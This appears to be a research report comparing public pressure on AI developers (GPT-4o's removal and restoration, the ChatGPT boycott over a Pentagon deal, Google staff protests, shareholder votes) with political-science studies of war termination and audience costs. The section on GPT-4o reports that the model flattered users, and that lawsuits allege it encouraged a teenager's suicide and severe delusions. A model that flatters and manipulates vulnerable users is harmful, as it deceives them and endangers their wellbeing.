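Companies first responded to *Gender Shades* by repairing their software, and several organisations later cited the paper when they restricted facial recognition. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, so companies may fix what the next audit is likely to measure and leave related faults alone. More accurate software also does not satisfy critics who object to the surveillance itself.

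### Where the restrictions stand

Microsoft's promise to wait for a federal law has lasted longer than the company may have expected. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 lawmakers were still trying to pass a moratorium that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress before using biometric surveillance.

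Amazon's restriction is also still in force, but a lawsuit has raised doubts about whether police follow it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, told Biometric Update (*Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*) that its terms prohibit police from using face comparison in criminal investigations, though they may use Rekognition for other purposes. Christopher Gatlin, who spent about 17 months in jail in Missouri, alleges that police identified him with Rekognition. The assault they were investigating took place in December 2020, six months after Amazon announced its pause. AWS said it did not know how the police had used the software because it does not look at customers' content without their agreement. If Gatlin is right, Amazon's decision did not stop the use critics were trying to prevent.

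Customers can decide for themselves to stop using an AI product. In February 2026 Milwaukee's police department suspended all use of facial recognition the day after a public hearing with more than three hours of testimony. The department still believed the technology was useful but said that public trust was far more valuable. The city's Fire and Police Commission could have ordered the police chief to stop, and members had openly discussed doing so, according to Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The department had been asking other agencies to run its searches, so it had no system of its own to dismantle.

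Detroit's police still use facial recognition, but rarely. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Three people sued after being wrongly arrested, and a 2024 settlement forced the department to tighten its rules. Searches had begun to fall before the settlement, so it cannot explain the whole decline. A study that counted only withdrawals would record no change in Detroit, even though searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025.

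## Does public opinion restrain deployment or keep products in service?

Google and Meta reversed themselves within days under pressure from people who wanted a feature removed. Users also campaign to keep products that other people consider harmful, and in 2025 OpenAI brought back a model in response to its users. "Public opinion" can mean the views of citizens answering a poll, a product's users, or a developer's employees or shareholders. These groups often disagree, and they have different ways to penalize a company that ignores them.

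### Americans want slower development but use more AI

Sixty-four percent of American adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

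People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults that September, found that very few wanted to halt AI completely. Most thought the US had to develop it faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down.

The result on speed does not seem to depend on one pollster's method. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure from seven months earlier, even though 16% of respondents answered "not sure". Pew has also asked for several years how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", most recently in a survey published in August (Pew Research Center, 2026).

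| Pollster and dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 (2,140 adults, margin of error 2.9 points) | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More concerned than excited 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |

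The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over roughly the same period, the share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier.

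Some people who worry about AI must also use it. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and about 49% used chatbots. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, belonged to both groups. The real overlap is probably larger.

Someone can reasonably want every AI developer to slow down and still keep a ChatGPT subscription, because cancelling it would mean losing a useful tool while barely slowing the industry. But a company that watches its sales will see no sign of this person's concern, or of any concern among the half of adults who do not use chatbots and so have nothing to cancel.

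Distrust may not make customers leave a particular company either, because it gives a user who distrusts every developer equally no reason to switch between them. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

Citizens can still affect developers by voting for politicians who would regulate them. But executives might discount that threat too, because in the AP-NORC poll 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who preferred one party were split almost evenly. Polls about the speed of AI also don't show which product people want a company to delay.

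### How users brought back GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change as an upgrade to its most advanced model and did not cite safety as a reason for removing GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of users protested within hours of OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to having no choice, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent taking away a child's plate.

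Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o and restored it for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

That warmth was close to what critics considered dangerous. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o in April because it flattered users, and the model still had a reputation for trying to please people. Later in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. In November seven more lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides or severe delusions.

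OpenAI kept GPT-4o available and tried to reproduce what its users liked. In October, Sam Altman promised a new version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to GPT-4o's, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users. Altman said the new version would act like a friend only if the user wanted that.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now offered more control over personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It again gave no safety reason and left the model available to software developers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users started building their own replacements.

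The 0.1% figure may understate how popular GPT-4o was, because it seems to cover all users, while OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model.

This is one of the clearest cases of the public changing a deployment decision. The reversal came almost immediately, OpenAI attributed it to users' feedback, and no other cause is apparent. The protest kept a contested model in ChatGPT for about six more months. A fairly small group succeeded because its members were paying customers who asked for something specific that OpenAI could quickly restore.

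However, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as a product decision, and it might have resisted users' demands to restore it if it had removed the model because of the harm it could do. It is also unclear how much harm the extra six months of access caused, because people who lost GPT-4o might have formed similar attachments to another chatbot.

### The ChatGPT boycott

Six months after users fought to keep GPT-4o, others deleted ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models because it thought they left too much room for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified systems, although Altman had just said that he shared Anthropic's limits.

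The best public figures on the boycott are estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published these for the United States:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | 28 February | Up 295% on the day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average | 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
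| ChatGPT downloads | 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users | 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users | 1 March | Down 2% on the week before |
| Claude downloads | 28 February | Up 51% on the day before |
| Claude in-app subscription revenue | 28 February | Up 25% on the day before |

The 2% fall in daily users is a better measure of the immediate damage than the 295% rise in uninstalls that made headlines. A large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve few people. If 0.1% of users normally delete an app each day, a 295% rise takes this to about 0.4%. The 13% fall in daily users also overstates the damage, because 28 February was a Saturday and the comparison with the previous week suggests that use normally drops at weekends. Cancellations of paid ChatGPT subscriptions would have affected OpenAI's income more, but Sensor Tower did not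 report how many there were.

The boycott lasted longer than a weekend. ChatGPT uninstalls peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9–15 March, according to Huang (2026) in *State of AI 2026*. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but by a narrower margin than before. In May, its app passed one billion monthly users worldwide.

ChatGPT's share of daily users of the main chatbot apps in the US fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). But the boycott cannot explain all of this change. Apptopia also reported that Claude's share had already more than doubled in February and that ChatGPT's had been falling for months. Many people seem to have added Claude without leaving ChatGPT. American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026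 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, according to Reuters (2026).

### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI kept the Pentagon deal, but Altman asked the Pentagon to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced additional terms, which it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

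| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Change announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Intelligence agencies | No specific exclusion | The Pentagon's agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement |
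| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by AI where law or policy requires a human | None |

The added clause on purchased data mattered because data brokers sell location and browsing records that the original wording might not have covered. But the word "intentional" leaves room for dispute about surveillance that officials call incidental. The public also has to rely on extracts that OpenAI chose to publish. Axios reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language when OpenAI announced it.

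A later disclosure made the contract harder to judge. Biddle obtained a contract document that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that the company had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

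Altman faced pressure from staff as well as users that weekend. Some OpenAI employees were angry, according to *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026). The researcher Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the deal was not worth it. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed later that year, asked for independent lawyers to analyse the new wording. Altman first admitted in a message to employees that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", which suggests he was at least partly trying to win them over.

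The criticism as a whole very probably caused the changes, since OpenAI had defended the original terms only two days earlier. The evidence for the boycott's role is weaker, because OpenAI announced the changes before uninstalls peaked, and there is no public record that the later, larger wave of uninstalls led to further changes.

Lai studied how users described their grievances, and the app-tracking companies Sensor Tower and Apptopia measured what people did with their phones. None of them tried to measure how much public opinion changes developers' decisions. Measuring this would require comparing what customers did before many such decisions, including decisions to change nothing. Developers' daily cancellation figures would make such a study much easier, but developers have little reason to publish them.

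### Employees at Google

Employees once persuaded Google to give up a military contract. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse after 2018. In June 2018 it also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

Staff had less success in 2026. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 100 of Google's AI employees asked chief scientist Jeff Dean to adopt the same limits as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. More than 900 Google employees eventually made a similar public demand.

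That spring, over 600 employees urged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They argued that secrecy would prevent Google from knowing how the Pentagon used its models. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google signed a classified contract the same day.

Google's contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful government use and gives Google no right to veto the Pentagon's operational decisions. It states that the system is "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said this wording had no legal weight. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI has said it keeps full control of its own.

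Resignations have not changed Google's course so far. *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director left in June. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). Kirsch said Google's oversight of military uses was not meaningful or sufficient. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

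Several things had changed since 2018. Far fewer employees signed the letters of 2026 than had joined the Maven protest. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms, so Google had reason to think it would lose more than one contract if it refused. By 1 May eight companies had agreements covering AI on classified networks, so executives could expect competitors to do the work if Google didn't. Two disputes are too few to show which of these changes mattered most.

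### Shareholder votes

Shareholders submitted eight proposals about AI at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart in the 2026 voting season, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). The IBM proposal received 2.4% of the vote. No founder controls IBM, so the low vote reflects investors' lack of interest.

AI proposals came to a vote when investors were rejecting most proposals of any kind. At Silicon Valley's 150 largest public companies, average support for proposals on all subjects fell from 20.4% in 2024 to 18.0% in 2025, according to *2025 Proxy Results* (Fenwick, 2025). Across the US market, only about 7% of proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

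Investors managing $1.15 trillion asked Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed them (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). But Alphabet's founders can outvote all its other shareholders. If they hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that wins half of the remaining votes, it will get only 24.5% support. A low vote total at a founder-controlled company can therefore hide considerable discontent among other shareholders.

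Companies could also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily in 2026, because staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission largely stopped reviewing their reasons for excluding them. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals on various subjects, and four still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Even when a proposal passes, it is usually only advisory, so directors can keep selling the product that investors questioned.

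## Does accountability make governments end wars sooner?

Wars are a stronger test than corporate decisions of whether accountability makes leaders give up a failing commitment, because voters can remove a president or prime minister, while shareholder votes rarely bind directors. Some leaders who fear losing office leave a war sooner, but others fight on.

### Why accountability could work either way

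Citizens are taxed for wars and die in them, so leaders who answer to citizens should want to leave a losing war early. Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) reasoned that if citizens hold a regime responsible for putting their well-being at risk, its leaders should be less willing to take risks. Consistent with this, Koch (2009), in *Governments, Partisanship, and Foreign Policy*, found that governments more likely to lose office had significantly shorter military disputes with other countries than secure governments did.

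But voters may also punish a leader for ending a war. A president who withdraws troops without a victory has to explain what the war achieved, and opponents can call the result a defeat. George Downs and David Rocke argued in 1994 that this threat can lead to "gambling for resurrection", in which a leader who is losing keeps fighting because only an unlikely victory would save their job.

In this account, voters know less about the war than the leader does, so they judge the leader by the result. Removing leaders who lose discourages reckless wars, but it also gives leaders a reason to keep fighting wars they are already losing.

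Suppose a state would lose 10 by ending a war now. If it continues, it has a 20% chance of gaining 20 and an 80% chance of losing 30, so the expected result is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 30 = −20, and the state should stop. But if voters will remove the leader after any loss, stopping means certain removal, while continuing gives the leader a 20% chance of staying in office. A leader who cares only about keeping the job will continue, and the state will lose another 10 on average.

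Unlike escalation of commitment, this requires no misjudgement. The leader is in the same position as a manager whose company has only one drug to develop.

Voters could avoid the problem by forgiving some leaders who stop early. If a leader who stops keeps office with probability *s*, and one who fights on and loses never does, stopping is safer for the leader whenever *s* is above 0.2. But voters would have to know that the leader had stopped early, and the leader would have to trust them to be lenient.

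### What leaders stand to lose

Some leaders who lose office also suffer exile, prison or death. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, distinguished them from leaders who only lose office and leaders who stay in power. He compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say.

Leaders of mixed regimes were the only ones likely to lose power and suffer further punishment even after a moderate defeat. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects their choices. Staying in office is worth 100 to a leader, losing it is worth 0, and losing it with further punishment is worth −100. Continuing the war offers a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of a disastrous defeat, after which any leader would be punished.

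| Regime | If the leader settles for a moderate loss | If the leader continues | Better choice for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Loses office: 0 | 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60 | Settle |
| Dictatorship | Stays in power: 100 | −60 | Settle |
| Mixed regime | Loses office and suffers punishment: −100 | −60 | Continue |

Goemans found that wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime was losing. In a book on the same theory, with case studies of Germany, Britain and France, Goemans argued that democracies prefer to appease the public by withdrawing quickly from wars they are not winning.

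The prediction for democracies depends on how dangerous a disastrous defeat would be for the leader personally. An American president who loses a distant war does not expect prison or exile. If even the worst defeat would only remove the president from office, continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 and settling is worth 0, so the president has the same reason to gamble as the leader in Downs and Rocke's account.

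Political scientists also disagree about whether democracies or autocracies punish leaders more for losing. *War outcomes and leader tenure* (Croco and Weeks, 2016) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It found that a war's outcome affected how long leaders stayed in office if people held them responsible for entering the war and domestic institutions made it possible to remove them. Democratic leaders generally meet the second condition, but only some autocrats do.

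### Leaders who inherit a war

If voters blame whoever started a war, a successor should find the war easier to end. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) called leaders culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during the war and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor, such as belonging to the same party.

Croco's presentation *Understanding Leader Behavior* describes data on 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. Since each state had one leader when it entered a war, about 105 leaders must have taken over during the fighting. Croco found that culpable leaders were more likely to achieve a favourable outcome, and that domestic audiences punished leaders who lost only if they were culpable.

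Culpable leaders may have done better because fear of punishment gave them a reason to hold out for better terms. They may also have had better wars to fight, since leaders tend to start wars they expect to win, while a successor may have taken power because the war was going badly. Croco accounted for the balance of forces, the enemy's aims and whether the state had joined voluntarily, which removes some of this difference but probably not all. A good outcome is also weak evidence of how long a war lasted, because a leader can win quickly.

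Prorok tested timing more directly and found that civil wars between 1980 and 2010 were less likely to end while culpable leaders were in power. This is the closest parallel to the California banks that wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. In both settings, the person responsible for the original decision seems to delay abandoning it.

Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017), however, concluded from their study of wars and defeats that leaders do not necessarily need to keep fighting to avoid punishment at home. A leader who can shift the blame to someone else, for instance by dismissing a minister, has less reason to gamble on continuing the war.

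Leaders can also spread the blame in advance. According to Hulme, American presidents risk a full-scale war only when Congress has formally authorised it, because lawmakers then share responsibility if the war fails. Sharing responsibility also gives many of the people with the power to end the war a reason to defend it.

### Approval ratings and party

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go Now?*, Koch and Sullivan tested whether leaders end wars as their own popularity falls. They studied 47 military interventions that the United States, Britain and France began between 1960 and 2000, each with at least 500 troops. No enemy threatened the intervening country's homeland in these wars, so its government could largely decide when to leave.

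Koch and Sullivan had 793 months of data on 46 interventions, after excluding one that lasted less than two days. Half the interventions lasted six months or less, and the longest lasted 128 months. The intervening country achieved its main aim in 29 of them and withdrew without achieving it in 15. Koch and Sullivan estimated how the monthly hazard rate of withdrawing short of victory depended on the leader's approval rating in the previous month and whether the leader's party was on the left or right.

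When their approval fell, some leaders became more likely to withdraw and others less likely. The table shows how much a 10-point fall changed the monthly chance of withdrawal, first in Koch and Sullivan's simplest model and then after they accounted for conditions such as troop numbers, unemployment and the type of enemy.

| Model | Leader from a left-wing party | Leader from a right-wing party |
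|---|---|---|
| Approval and party only | Up about 80% | Down about 36% |
| With 16 further variables | 13 times as high | Down 52% |

Koch and Sullivan argue that unpopular leaders turn to their core supporters. Left-wing voters tend to prefer domestic spending, so a left-wing leader can win some of them back by ending a war. Right-wing voters are more likely to punish a leader for making concessions. When approval was between about 45% and 55%, the leader's party made little difference.

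The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The larger model used 19 variables to explain only 15 withdrawals, so an estimate such as "13 times" is very unstable. Koch and Sullivan also ran the simpler model for each country separately. The effects pointed in the same direction in all three countries, but none was statistically significant.

Their study also offers some evidence that successors withdraw more easily. The chance of withdrawal more than doubled after a different party took power, but this happened in only seven interventions. In an analysis limited to American and British interventions, the change of party made no detectable difference. Voters may also replace a government because a war is going badly, in which case the failing war would explain both the new government and the withdrawal.

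The Iraq War came after the period Koch and Sullivan studied. President George W. Bush, a Republican, had an approval rating of about 70% shortly after the invasion in 2003 and below 40% by December 2005. In January 2007, two months after his party lost control of Congress, he announced that he would send 21,500 more troops. His decision fits their prediction for right-wing leaders and is hard to reconcile with the idea that unpopularity alone makes democratic leaders give up.

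### Opposition in Congress

Congress can object to a war at any time, while voters must wait up to four years for a presidential election. In *After the Rubicon*, Kriner (2010) argued that lawmakers influence wars even when they fail to pass laws, because bills, hearings and public criticism make it politically harder for a president to continue fighting. In a review of the book, Linda Fowler of Dartmouth College wrote that it showed that the balance of party power in Congress explained the length of American conflicts better than the usual strategic factors did.

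One of the book's cases is the deployment of US Marines to Beirut from 1982 to 1984. In October 1983 Congress authorised them to stay for 18 months. Later that month a bombing killed 241 American service members, and in February 1984 President Ronald Reagan announced that the Marines would leave the city. Congress had not ordered the withdrawal, though many members were calling for it. The Lebanese army was also collapsing in Beirut, which gave Reagan a military reason to pull the Marines out.

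Kriner (2009) counted the days of congressional hearings that criticised the Bush administration's conduct of the Iraq war, from the invasion to April 2008. Republicans controlled the House throughout the first four years and held or allowed about 50 days of such hearings. Democrats held 65 in their first 15 months in charge. The monthly average was about four times as high under divided government, and still about twice as high after Kriner accounted for casualties, major events in Iraq and how often Congress was in session.

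The election changed who controlled the committees, but most of the failings that Congress investigated in early 2007, such as shortages of body armour and the poor treatment of wounded veterans at the Walter Reed hospital, were already known before the vote. A body with full power to investigate may therefore make little use of it while allies of the executive are in charge.

Even vigorous hearings did not end the Iraq War. In 2007 the Democrats tried and failed to use Congress's control of funding to impose a timetable for withdrawal, as Good Authority's *What 9/11 taught us about the president, Congress, and who makes war* recounts. American troops stayed until December 2011, almost five years after the Democrats took over the committees, and left under an agreement that Bush had signed in 2008.

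Critics in Congress may still have influenced the public. Kriner's article for LSE (2014) reported that Americans whose representatives had repeatedly and intensely criticised the Iraq War were significantly more likely to think it a mistake and to oppose staying in Iraq. Some of those representatives were probably critical because their voters already opposed the war, so it is hard to know how much they changed public opinion.

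Some scholars give Congress much less credit. Burns, a political scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, wrote during the war with Iran that Congress had mostly offered "only feeble and ineffective opposition" to presidents who used force without its approval. Lawmakers may also gain little by objecting early. According to Oakes's (2025) review of *Checking the Costs of War*, Benjamin Fordham found in his chapter that early opponents of a war won no greater reward from voters when it later became unpopular. Oakes also noted that the book's chapters on public opinion leave it unclear whether voters' opposition limits what presidents do.

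### When the press can raise the alarm

Voters cannot punish a failure they have not heard about. Matthew Baum and Philip Potter argued in *War and Democratic Constraint* (2015) that the public restrains leaders only when opposition politicians are strong and independent enough to warn the public and the media carry those warnings to enough people. A free press has less to report if no prominent politician is objecting, and few voters hear the opposition's objections if the media do not cover them.

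Baum and Potter compared democracies by how many political parties they had and how much access their citizens had to the media. Governments were more constrained where both were high. For example, they were less likely to start military conflicts and more reluctant to join the American-led coalition in Iraq.

This evidence concerns entering wars more than ending them. Countries with many parties also tend to have coalition governments, in which a junior partner can block a war without help from journalists. The number of parties may therefore reflect this veto power as well as warnings raised outside the government.

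The Iraq hearings suggest that press coverage can move even a reluctant legislature, but not for long. Under the Republicans, critical hearings peaked in the summer of 2004, after news organisations published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Even then, Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman whom Kriner quotes, complained that the House Armed Services Committee took only five hours of testimony on the abuse. The House had once spent 140 hours on whether President Bill Clinton had misused the White House Christmas card list. After the scandal faded, Republican committee chairs again blocked most inquiries.

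### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan began in October 2001 and continued under four American presidents. Croco's definition makes a prediction for each of them:

| President | Culpable? | Prediction | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | Yes, he started the war | Fight on | Fought on until he left office |
| Barack Obama | No, he came from the other party | Freer to leave | Sent tens of thousands more troops, then withdrew most of them |
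| Donald Trump | Yes, through his party | Fight on | Added troops in 2017, then agreed in 2020 to leave |
| Joe Biden | No, by party | Freer to leave | Withdrew in 2021 |

The prediction is right about Bush and Biden but fits Obama and Trump poorly, though Obama paired his increase in troops with a timetable for withdrawal, partly because of domestic pressure, according to Good Authority. A president's party is also a rough guide to whom the public holds responsible. Trump belonged to Bush's party but had campaigned against long foreign wars, so voters may not have blamed him for this one. Biden had voted as a senator in 2001 to authorise the use of force and had been Obama's vice president, though he argued then against sending so many more troops.

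Trump's agreement with the Taliban, signed in February 2020, committed the United States to leave Afghanistan by 1 May 2021. Biden took office with about 2,500 troops still there. If they stayed past the deadline, the Taliban were likely to resume attacking them. On 14 April he announced that they would all leave by 11 September, and he later brought the date forward to 31 August.

Most of the public supported Biden's decision to withdraw from Afghanistan, but few people were pressing him to act. A Morning Consult and Politico poll in April 2021 put support at 69%. Yet the evening newscasts of the three main American networks had given Afghanistan a combined total of about five minutes in all of 2020, according to the Tyndall Report, which tracks them. Biden's approval rating in Gallup's April poll was 57%, so he was not trying to rescue his popularity either. Koch and Sullivan's results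 would have predicted that such a popular left-wing president would stay.

The deadline he inherited and his own long-held doubts about the war explain the timing better than polls or press coverage do. Public opinion may have made the decision easier, since he could expect most voters to approve.

Coverage surged after Biden decided to withdraw. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, and on 26 August a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Support for the withdrawal in the Morning Consult and Politico poll fell to 49% in mid-August. Despite intense criticism in the press, Biden did not reverse the decision. He sent troops back temporarily to protect the evacuation but kept to his deadline, and the last American forces left on 30 August.

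Voters seemed to distinguish between the decision to leave Afghanistan and how the government carried it out. In a Pew survey in late August, 54% of Americans said that withdrawing was right, but only 26% thought the administration had handled the situation well. Biden's approval rating fell to 49% in Gallup's August poll and 43% in September, though a new wave of COVID-19 and rising prices probably also contributed to the fall.

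Croco found that the public usually does not punish leaders who lose a war they did not start. Biden's experience suggests that this protection is limited when the defeat is shown on live television. It also helps explain why earlier presidents stayed in Afghanistan. Even if they doubted the war could be won, each could avoid presiding over a collapse by keeping enough troops there and leaving the final decision to a successor.

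### How far the comparison with companies goes

Koch and Sullivan found that the chance of withdrawing from a war rose by about 3% with each month closer to the next election, which adds up to almost 40% over a year. A president must face re-election or leave office by a fixed date, but founders with voting control of their companies may never face such a deadline.

A founder whose job is secure has less reason than a president to gamble for resurrection. The leader in the example above kept fighting only because stopping meant certain removal. Founders who would keep their jobs either way can choose the smaller loss, 10 from stopping rather than an expected 20 from continuing, provided that the losses fall on their company and not on other people. A hired chief executive whose board will dismiss them for a failed product is closer to the president's position and has more reason to gamble.

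Companies with entrenched founders also lack the regular changes of leader that democracies have. The United States needed three changes of president to leave Afghanistan.

Koch and Sullivan's finding about left-wing and right-wing leaders applies more easily to AI developers, because executives also depend on particular supporters. Investors may want a profitable product to stay on sale, and its most devoted users may campaign for it, as they did for GPT-4o. An executive under pressure may then keep the product to satisfy these supporters, much as Bush sent more troops to Iraq when most of the public had turned against the war.

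## Do public promises to stop bind AI developers as promises bind states?

Founders with voting control may never face an election, but several AI developers have publicly promised to halt work on a model if it becomes too dangerous. Political scientists have spent three decades studying whether public promises bind presidents and prime ministers.

### How a public threat can bind a leader

An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers at home for failing to carry out a public threat or promise. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each state's leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down rises the longer the public confrontation lasts.

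Suppose a leader would lose 5 by conceding a disputed territory and 8 by fighting for it. The leader will concede, and an opponent who knows this can ignore a private threat. But if a public threat adds 4 to the loss from conceding, the leader would lose 9 by conceding and so will fight. The public threat is also evidence that the leader means to fight, because a leader who did not would be less likely to make it.

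A developer's promise could work the same way. If halting a model would cost $50 million and breaking a promise to halt would cost $30 million in lost customers and staff, the developer will break the promise. If breaking it would cost $60 million, the developer will halt. Competitors who believed the penalty was that large could then slow down too, with less fear of falling behind.

### What happens when a president breaks a promise

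Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid threats they may not carry out, so the largest audience costs seldom appear in the historical record. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) avoided this selection problem by running an experiment within opinion surveys. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to drive the invaders back, then did nothing. Tomz also varied the invader's government, motive and power, and the American interests at stake.

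The empty threat lowered public support for the president by 16 percentage points, and the drop was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down. Asked why they disapproved, 72% of respondents cited the president saying one thing and doing another.

However, some people may dislike a leader making a threat at all. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated this "belligerence cost" from the penalty for inconsistency and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. The relative size of the two costs depended on who the leader's supporters were. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) attributed more of the penalty to voters thinking the leader incompetent.

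A promise to halt is a promise not to do something, and Tomz did not test promises of that kind. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested them in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, with 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014. Each difference below is between a president who broke a commitment and one who reached the same outcome, war or no war, by keeping one.

| What the president did | Approval | Difference |
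|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% | – |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | −22 points |
| The same, citing new information | 65% | +14 points |
| Threatened force, then used it | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | −12 points |
| The same, citing new information | 51% | −2 points, not significant |

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had tested the new-information excuse in 2012. In their study, 39% approved of a president who cited new information when abandoning a threat, against 33% for one who had never made a threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both studies, the president had the agreement of military experts as well as new information. A follow-up by Levy and colleagues found that either new intelligence or expert agreement reduced the penalty, and that intelligence reduced it slightly more.

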